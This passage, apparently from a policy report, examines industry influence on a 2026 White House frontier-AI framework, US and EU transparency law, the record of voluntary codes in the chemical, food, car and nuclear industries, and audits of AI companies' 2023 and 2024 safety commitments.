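| Exclusion of open models | It moved, but people dispute whether the public lost | Some companies campaigned for open models; nobody has tied the exclusion to them |
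| No public incident reporting | Nobody has shown that an earlier version included it | Unknown |

The **exemption for A/B tests** is the only feature that reports connect to a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies plainly intended to get it. It would serve the public interest if it is limited to minor changes, but not if it is unlimited. The case for capture therefore depends on the exemption's wording, a few sentences that the White House has not published.

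After the June order, officials changed the policy to exclude open models from review. This may well have left the public worse off. Review before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall copies of them, while a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington. But Chinese developers might never have volunteered for an American review, and open models help researchers study how models work.

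If any part of the industry captured the rule-maker, it was probably not the three companies that edited the draft. In the same month, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described two of them as allies against open models.

Open-model developers may not have gained from the exclusion. Some of them told Nolan that customers might now prefer closed models as "government-approved". The exclusion could then help OpenAI and Anthropic, although a benefit they did not seek would not meet the standard.

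The public has a strong interest in learning about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. Leaving public incident reports out of the framework counts as a shift only if an earlier draft required them. The framework could also be compared with state law, but California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to report incidents to the state, so it would be a stretch to call the lack of a public reporting duty a move away from that law.

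None of the three features meets the full standard on the public evidence. That is a weak defence of the framework, because the White House is withholding the documents that could prove or disprove capture. The standard suits scholars explaining a finished policy, but a legislator deciding whether to require disclosure can reasonably act on much less evidence.

Some critics worry instead that the framework will be too burdensome. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. A framework can be both burdensome and captured if the burden falls mainly on rivals, but that is harder to argue here because the framework excludes open models.

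### Cohere's objection and the leading developers' answer

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel, set out the full case against them in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He wants guardrails, but he doesn't want a few companies to write them while also influencing how fast the technology develops.

The essay's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designated three firms whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but did not publish criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three designated firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites a 1985 European competition exemption for carmakers, who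 had argued that modern cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

The rating agencies are a close parallel in some ways. The White House has classified the threshold for its framework, so a small developer cannot find out whether it qualifies. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would certify the auditors who check its founders. But publishing the criteria might not be enough to keep a market open to new competitors. In 2006 Congress made the SEC accept applications from rating agencies under public criteria, and the same three agencies still dominate the business.

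Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with the companies it accuses. Hanley and Rao (2026), who don't share that interest, reach a similar view in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, where they call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

When the Associated Press asked Anthropic and OpenAI what they stood to gain from their warnings, the companies addressed the general suspicion but not Gomez's essay. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training, and a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI representatives have also argued that the labs need independent auditors if the government won't regulate.

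This fairly explains why the companies are acting at all. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risk to humanity as a "HOAX", so waiting for a federal law could mean having no rules. It doesn't explain why three companies should write the standard without Cohere, universities or the public. Anthropic's proposal to fund evaluators with government money or a common industry fund partly addresses the problem of developers paying their own evaluators, but under the industry fund the evaluators' income would still come from developers as a group.

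### What US law requires

If an agency had issued the White House framework as a binding rule, it would have had to use notice and comment. It would have had to answer significant comments and keep the final rule a "logical outgrowth" of its proposal, as courts put it. If a company had persuaded officials to add something that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal, the agency would have had to ask for comments again. For significant rules that the president's budget office reviews, Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, also requires the agency to identify afterwards the substantive changes made during the review, and the budget office to disclose its meetings with outsiders.

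The framework may escape these duties because it is voluntary. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out notice and comment, exempts general statements of policy. The Act also covers agencies but not the president, and courts generally do not count White House offices as agencies if they only advise the president. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a mix of administration officials will run the reviews instead of a single agency, so it is unclear whom a challenger would sue.

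A challenger could argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. In *Appalachian Power* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside Environmental Protection Agency guidance because officials were treating it as binding. The analyst Jessica Ji has called the White House's approach a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once officials see a national security risk, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai. But much of the pressure on developers comes from export controls, and Congress has exempted those from notice and comment too. Developers are the challengers who could most easily show a court that the framework had harmed them, but they have little reason to provoke the officials who review their models.

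The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 deals more directly with private advice. It applies to groups that include outsiders and that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a group needs a charter and a membership "fairly balanced" in points of view. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its minutes and papers available. A committee of only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would struggle to meet the balance requirement.

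Whether the law covers the July edits may depend on whether the three companies submitted a joint text or each returned its own copy, which the press reports leave unclear. The Act concerns advice from a group, so separate copies would probably fall outside it. A joint text looks much more like a group's advice. But the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Public Citizen* (1989), when it exempted an American Bar Association committee that regularly advised the Justice Department on judicial nominees. The association had created the committee itself, and the government did not control it. Companies that decided on their own to write together could make the same argument. The case for applying the Act would be stronger if officials had asked the three to form a group and agree on a text, but nobody has reported that they did.

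Courts have also protected private consultation in the White House. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy, and two groups sued, alleging that energy executives had in effect been members. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a group of officials becomes an advisory committee only if outsiders have a vote or a veto over its decisions. Under that test, a company could attend every meeting and propose every sentence without making the group an advisory committee, as long as officials kept the final say.

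The public might be able to obtain developers' edits under the Freedom of Information Act more easily than the officials' own draft. In *Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers from Native American tribes as internal government documents, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests in a dispute over water. Companies that edit rules for their own products are in a similar position. The government could still withhold confidential business information, and it might argue that edits marked on a draft would reveal the draft. The Act also does not cover White House offices that only advise the president.

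For now, outsiders cannot get an official list of participants. The White House would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said there was "no visibility" into who was helping to shape it and that the public could not judge the quality of its benchmarks.

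### What European lobbying rules add

The European Union's rules would at least have made the list of participants easier to compile. Lobbyists who want to meet senior Commission officials generally have to join a public register, where they state their clients, interests and spending. Commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and all Commission managers have had to since January 2025. A 2001 law also lets people request documents from the EU institutions, with exceptions for commercial interests and unfinished decisions.

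These rules show who met whom and on what subject, but not which sentence a company wanted to change. Germany's lobbying register, where the joint letter on the code appeared, requires the papers themselves. The EU rules also fit the code's drafting poorly, because the chairs were outside experts and not Commission managers. A company's meeting with a chair could matter more than one with a commissioner and leave less of a record.

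### How NIST wrote a voluntary framework in public

An agency can draft a voluntary framework openly even when no law requires it to. In 2020 Congress told NIST to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It then released full drafts in March and August 2022, held public workshops and issued the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments, which NIST posted online.

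Developers took part in all of this, and the agency used what they knew. But an advocacy group could read a company's request, dispute it in the next round and check the following draft to see which side the agency had taken.

NIST had an easier task in some respects. It took 18 months, long enough for several new generations of models to appear, while the June 2026 order gave officials 60 days. Its framework gives organisations general advice on identifying, measuring and managing risks. Companies had less at stake because the framework doesn't determine whether the government examines a particular model before launch. It also contains no classified test. The open process did not make the framework a strong rule, since developers don't have to follow it and nobody checks whether they do.

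But officials could have taken public comments for much less than 18 months. OpenAI published its blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology had published a provision-by-provision analysis by June 18. Officials who received a draft from their staff in early July could have given the public two weeks to read everything except the benchmark and thresholds, and still met the August deadline.

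### Proposals for better safeguards

Publishing drafts and edits would be the best way to show whether developers had informed the rule-maker or captured it. Readers could see that a company had corrected a technical mistake in one clause and removed a duty in another. The government could withhold classified details and trade secrets, and could delay publication until the framework was final if early release would disrupt the work. But with a delay, outsiders might see changes too late to object. Advocacy groups recovered some of their losses in the European code only because they saw them in time.

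The usual objection is that companies will be less frank if rivals and journalists can read their comments. That is convincing when a comment describes a security flaw, but much less so when it asks to cut a review from 30 days to 14, since a company that can defend the request privately should be able to defend it in public. A better objection is that companies would make their real requests by phone, so officials would need to log conversations that led to a change as well as the written edits.

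Requiring officials to answer comments would make them explain why they accepted a request. If the White House had to give its reasons for excluding open models, readers could compare those reasons with the industry's arguments and the evidence. Wagner's work suggests this could backfire, because a duty to answer everything rewards whoever writes the most. The government could limit the length of comments and answer them by issue instead of one at a time. For a voluntary framework, a ten-page explanation of the main choices would probably be enough, and officials could write it in days.

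Neither measure helps people who cannot afford to take part. In California, the utilities regulator can order utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and the utilities recover the money from customers. The Federal Trade Commission had a similar programme in the 1970s, until Congress turned against it. An AI version could pay for engineers to check developers' claims, such as how long a benchmark takes to run or whether an exemption is wider than it looks. Developers should not provide the money directly or at their discretion, because there is evidence that nonprofits comment alongside the companies that fund them.

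Whoever distributes the money gains influence over who speaks, and an administration might fund only friendly groups. California reduces this problem by paying after the decision, for contributions the regulator can identify, but small groups then have to find the money in advance. Funding also would not give outsiders access to unreleased models. To answer some questions, they would need to test a model under a confidentiality agreement, as government testers do.

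At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. The public would then benefit from the companies' knowledge without the companies being in charge. But a formal seat gives participants little influence by itself, as the organisations that could not unmute themselves in the European drafting meetings found.

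## What voluntary rules written with industry achieved outside AI

Chemical makers, food companies, carmakers and nuclear operators adopted voluntary rules that they wrote or helped write, and enough time has passed for researchers to study the results. The companies wanted to win back public trust, avoid legislation, or both.

### Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster hurt every company. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

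The industry wrote the rules itself, and they contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

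The two researchers tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out polluting more than comparable companies and then improved more slowly than non-members.

The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison group, Responsible Care would have looked like a success.

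It is less certain that members improved more slowly than non-members than that they did not improve faster. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that check relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could have missed a real effect. Non-members also began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because Responsible Care drew attention to them, and comparing members with non-members would hide that benefit.

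King and Lenox suggested that the programme was weak because members shared a reputation rather than a physical resource. When one fishing boat takes too many fish, other crews catch less, but when one chemical company pollutes a river, the others suffer only if the public finds out. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving their image instead of their factories.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, adjusting statistically for companies' choice of whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that members had about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. Members had more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions, because an accident can destroy a company's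 plant and make the news.

From 2005 the association required members to have outside certification, which critics had long wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the emissions of 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no measurable change in accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). One likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, not whether it met a pollution limit.

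### Salt reduction in England

England tried two kinds of voluntary rule on the food industry. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, made salt reduction a policy. It consulted food companies, then published salt targets for 85 categories of food in 2006. Officials set each target at a level that the less salty products in the category had already reached, according to *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, so companies could not easily call it impossible. The agency monitored the salt in food and tested urine samples to measure how much salt people ate. Ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did not comply.

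The government moved nutrition policy to the Department of Health in 2010 and launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011. Companies now chose from a list of pledges and reported their own progress. MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues (2015) wrote in *Food and the responsibility deal* that most of the advocacy groups in the deal later left, and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed. All three belonged to the campaign that helped design the earlier targets, so they had a stake in the comparison.

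Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) compared trends in salt intake before and after 2011, using national surveys that collected urine over 24 hours.

| | Yearly fall in daily salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 grams | 0.11 grams |
| Women | 0.12 grams | 0.07 grams |

They estimated that the slower decline caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018.

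The change in the trend is better supported than the number of illnesses, but the evidence for it also has weaknesses. The main analysis used only two surveys from after the change, in 2011 and 2014. It also assumed that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the same rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London called this assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, in which case progress would have slowed under either policy. When Laverty and colleagues assumed a decline that naturally levelled off, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases fell to 6,100.

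Evidence from the companies' own plans suggests that diminishing returns may not be the only cause of the slowdown. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) read the plans that companies and other organisations had filed for six food pledges, and judged whether the deal had prompted each of the 312 actions listed (*Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*).

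| Did the deal prompt the action? | Number of actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly | 116 | 37% |
| No, it was already under way or finished | 114 | 37% |

Nearly half the organisations that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but Knai and colleagues judged that the deal had prompted none of them to do so. The researchers took the plans at face value, which favoured the deal, although some organisations may have described their plans badly because they had little guidance. Eastmure (2022) blamed the deal's design, finding that the largest retailers and food brands had influenced its development and could carry on as usual.

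Companies had a reason to want stricter rules. MacGregor and colleagues reported that some food manufacturers said they would cut salt if their competitors had to do the same. The same need for assurance about competitors might lead AI developers to write a joint text, but a menu of optional pledges does not provide that assurance.

### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that they wanted to avoid EU legislation.

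This agreement was far more precise than Responsible Care, and outsiders could check compliance. Governments collected data on every new car, and the Commission published the averages each year. But the target applied to each association as a whole, so no single company was responsible for missing it, and there was no fine.

ACEA's average was 153.3 grams in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), so the carmakers had made about 70% of the promised cut. The average fell by 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, but by almost 4 grams a year over the next two years. The Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose a binding law.

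The threat of a law probably contributed to the faster cuts, but other factors did too. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The recession of 2008 may have contributed as well. However, the European Commission found that engine power had not fallen and that weight had hardly changed, so buyers had not simply switched to much smaller cars.

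In 2009 the European Union passed *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009*, which set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. Until 2018, a company that exceeded its target by 5 grams would pay €235 for each car it sold. New cars reached the old voluntary target of 140 grams in 2010, two years late, according to Transport & Environment's *Mandatory limits reduce prices*. By 2015 the official average was about 120 grams, well below the legal limit.

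Cars' official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2015, but their emissions on the road fell by only about 8%, based on estimates from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. It estimated that cars emitted about 9% more in real driving than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Carmakers had learned to do well on the laboratory test. The binding rule worked better than the voluntary one, judged by official test results, but it also gave companies a stronger reason to exploit the test's flaws.

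### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write operating standards and inspect every plant. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room.

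The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to nuclear operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant. INPO graded each plant and told the chief executives the results at a private meeting, so the head of a poorly run company had to face the people whose businesses that company endangered. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

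Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and note that INPO twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC.

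Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Every operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members for comparison, and his evidence that INPO caused the improvement comes mainly from interviews and documents. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and an operator loses money whenever a reactor stops, so shutdowns might have fallen without INPO.

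INPO's inspections could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of inspections.

### Negotiated rulemaking

Companies can also help write binding rules. In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency invites companies, advocacy groups and others to agree on a rule's text before it publishes the proposal for public comment. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits because the likely opponents would already have accepted the text.

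Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3 years for similar EPA rules. Opponents took 6 of the 12 negotiated rules (50%) to court, compared with 26% of the agency's significant rules overall.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. With three fewer lawsuits, the rate would have been 25%, about the same as for other rules. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, objected that Coglianese had included rules on which the negotiators never fully agreed, and had counted minor lawsuits. By Harter's count, negotiation cut the time needed to make a rule by about a third.

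Neither measured whether negotiation made the rules stronger. The procedure also requires an agency to invite the companies' opponents, which was not the case for the July 2026 edits to the White House framework. If a text that both sides helped write does not reliably prevent disputes, one edited only by companies is unlikely to do so.

### Comparing the cases

The table divides the chemical and salt cases in two, because their rules changed partway through.

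| Voluntary rule | Credible threat of law | Outside checking | Penalties | Shared exposure to one company's accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Weak | None | None used | Reputation only | No better than non-members on emissions |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Weak | Paid certifiers | Loss of membership | Reputation only | Certification made no measurable difference |
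| Salt targets, 2003–2010 | Strong | A government agency | None beyond the threat | Little | Salt intake fell steadily |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011–2017 | Weak | Mostly self-reports | None | Little | The fall slowed by almost half |
| Carmakers' agreement, 1998–2008 | Weak until 2007, then strong | Official yearly figures | None | Little | About 70% of the promised cut |
| INPO, from 1979 | Strong | Other operators and the NRC | Insurance costs, lost jobs, shutdown by the NRC | Very high | Large improvement, with no comparison group |

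A credible threat of law is the factor most consistently associated with better results, as the bargaining model predicts. Both of the more successful cases involved such a threat, and the carmakers cut emissions faster once a law was coming.

Outside checks seem to help only when someone acts on the results. It was clear each year that the carmakers were falling behind, but they faced no consequences for most of the decade. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists both impartial checks and pressure from government or advocacy groups among the features of effective programmes.

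Penalties written into the voluntary rule itself seem to matter less. The early salt targets had none, and companies still made progress because they had reason to fear something worse.

**Shared exposure** is the hardest feature to judge. In both the chemical and nuclear industries, a disaster at one company hurt its competitors, but only the nuclear operators built a system with strong enforcement. They had more at stake because the government could close their plants, while a chemical company with a bad reputation could usually keep selling chemicals.

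Who wrote the rules does not explain the results well. The nuclear and chemical industries both wrote their own, but the nuclear industry's INPO standards seem to have worked much better than the chemical industry's codes.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but cannot establish them. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. The features also tend to occur together. When England replaced its salt programme, it weakened the targets, the monitoring and the threat of a law at about the same time, so nobody can say which change mattered most. The results are not comparable either, because grams of salt and reactor shutdowns have no common scale.

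The choice of cases creates another problem. People write about INPO because it is a famous success and about the carmakers because they missed a famous target, while many voluntary rules are never studied. In *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), the RSPB, a British conservation charity, was surprised to find that nobody had systematically evaluated voluntary approaches, although governments were already promoting them as an alternative to regulation.

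### How frontier AI compares

Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation. People frightened by the break-in at Hugging Face may not care whose models were responsible, and developers could respond by improving their safety or their publicity. US law required chemical plants to report their emissions, so researchers were able to discover that Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, was not reducing them. AI developers publish no comparable figures, so a weak AI code could look successful for much longer. The failure of chemical certification is also a reason for caution about the outside auditors that AI developers have promised to hire, because confirming that a company has a safety process does not test whether its models are safe.

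Officials could copy the salt programme's method by setting each requirement at the level the most careful developer has already reached, which would make it hard for other developers to call it unworkable. However, salt can be measured the same way every year, while a test that challenges today's models may be useless for next year's. Like the Responsibility Deal, the White House framework gives outsiders little to check, though government testers can examine the models directly and need not rely on companies' reports.

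The carmakers had ten years to keep their promise, and the EU waited most of that time before proposing a law. Ten years would be a very long wait in AI, where developers release new models every few months. A model can score well on a benchmark and still behave dangerously in use, just as a car can pass a laboratory test and still pollute on the road.

The nuclear comparison appeals most to developers because a small industry that feared a single accident ran INPO and kept its plant grades private. But nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers. They lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

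The Price-Anderson Act also makes nuclear operators help pay for each other's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers don't have to pay for each other's accidents, though Congress could require it. They also have no equivalent of the NRC, since the export controls of June 2026 followed no published standard. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their planned standards body without government oversight, it will have no regulator to turn to when a member ignores it, as INPO had with the NRC.

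## Whether AI developers kept the commitments they helped write

AI developers have had less time to keep or break their promises than chemical companies or carmakers had, but researchers have already checked two sets of promises, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed AI risks with officials at the White House in May 2023, but there are no public drafts showing who proposed which clause.

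Officials made one visible change between the first two rounds, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, while the September commitments covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best one. A new model that beat its developer's previous one but not GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would therefore have been exempt under the July wording but covered under the September wording. The change probably mattered most to the September signers, such as Cohere and Stability AI, since few of them were likely to overtake the leaders.

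The three-page text did not state how much effort was enough. In one commitment, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, among other aims. A company that gave one talk on child safety and a company that redesigned its product could both claim to have kept that commitment. Companies with very different businesses also agreed to nearly identical terms, so some promised to protect model weights although they developed few models of their own.

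Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original wording. One was whether a company included AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Two researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about a quarter. The whole team then settled these answers and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A company and an official reading the same documents would probably disagree about as often.

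The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

| What companies promised | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
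| Share information about risks | 53% | All joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Most companies showed nothing |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies showed nothing |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models |
| Report what models can and cannot do | 64% | Every company reported capabilities |
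| Study risks to society | 55% | The wording was too broad to judge consistently |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

The study gives two different averages for the security of model weights. They differ only because Palantir has a score of zero in one part of the study and full marks in another.

The highest score, for marking AI-generated content, is also the most misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models received full credit by default. Such a company could get four of the 30 points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make these models still averaged 84%.

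The July signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. The first seven were better placed to influence the text, so they may have promised mostly what they already did. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. But Inflection, one of the seven, scored only 37%. The other six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Most of the six are also very large companies with plenty of staff to document what they do.

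These scores measure what companies disclose, which can understate or overstate what they do. Only the commitment on reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its weights well scores zero if it keeps the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, while one that publishes an excellent policy gets the point even if it ignores the policy. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

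Evidence about conduct is harder to find. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At least one developer was cooperating much more closely by 2026, when the institute spent weeks testing Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch.

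### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Before the next summit, in France, each would publish a policy for managing severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which required each company to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and describe what it would do if it reached them. In the extreme, each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

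The companies promised a specific product by a specific date, so anyone could check whether they delivered it. However, each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

The deadline was February 10, 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 20. About a month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed published policies from 12 of the 20 in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

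| | Published a safety policy | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| The first 16 signers | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| The four later signers | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The list includes xAI's policy, although it was only a draft. It excludes IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's policy for AI that runs on devices, because METR counted neither as a policy on severe risks.

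Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The commitments therefore prompted at most seven of the original signers' ten policies, and some of those seven companies might have followed the first three even without the commitments.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had met every part of the promise, and found that most had not, including Meta and xAI. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison counted 12 policies, the same number as the March edition, so the companies that missed the deadline still had not published one ten months later.

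METR also compared what the 12 policies contain.

| Element | Number of policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds based on capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
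| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company explained how it might change its policy, but four did not set conditions for halting development. A policy without a capability threshold does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which also allowed thresholds based on estimated risk. Cohere's policy is harder to excuse because, by METR's count, it has no conditions for halting development or deployment.

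### From company policies to government frameworks

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones. The Seoul summit then asked 16 companies to write them, and the EU code and California's SB 53 later made them part of developers' obligations. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the principles behind these voluntary policies had helped inform the new rules. The company has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund and published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes company policies as a foundation for regulation.

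The 2023 White House commitments spread in a similar way. The Seoul text lists "current best practices" that signers promise to follow, which cover the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order. Terms that companies had settled with one government became an international standard of good practice in ten months.

Governments can copy an idea from a company's policy into their own text, as the EU code does when it requires signers to define measurable levels of risk. A company that later rewrites its policy must still meet the code. Governments can instead require each company to follow whatever policy it has published, as SB 53 largely does, so a company can change its duties by changing its policy.

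Suppose a developer promises to stop training if a model can help design a new pathogen and its weights are not safe from foreign spies. In March, the developer expects to reach that point by June. If it deletes the promise in April and publishes its reasons, it can keep training in June without breaking its policy. A law requiring developers to follow their policies would not prevent this unless it also set minimum standards or required approval for changes.

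The Seoul text has a similar weakness. It lets companies' approaches "evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

Anthropic now keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal obligations, so changing the Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically change what the law requires of the company. But the separation also means that officials who admired a promise in the voluntary policy cannot assume the legal document contains it.

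### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

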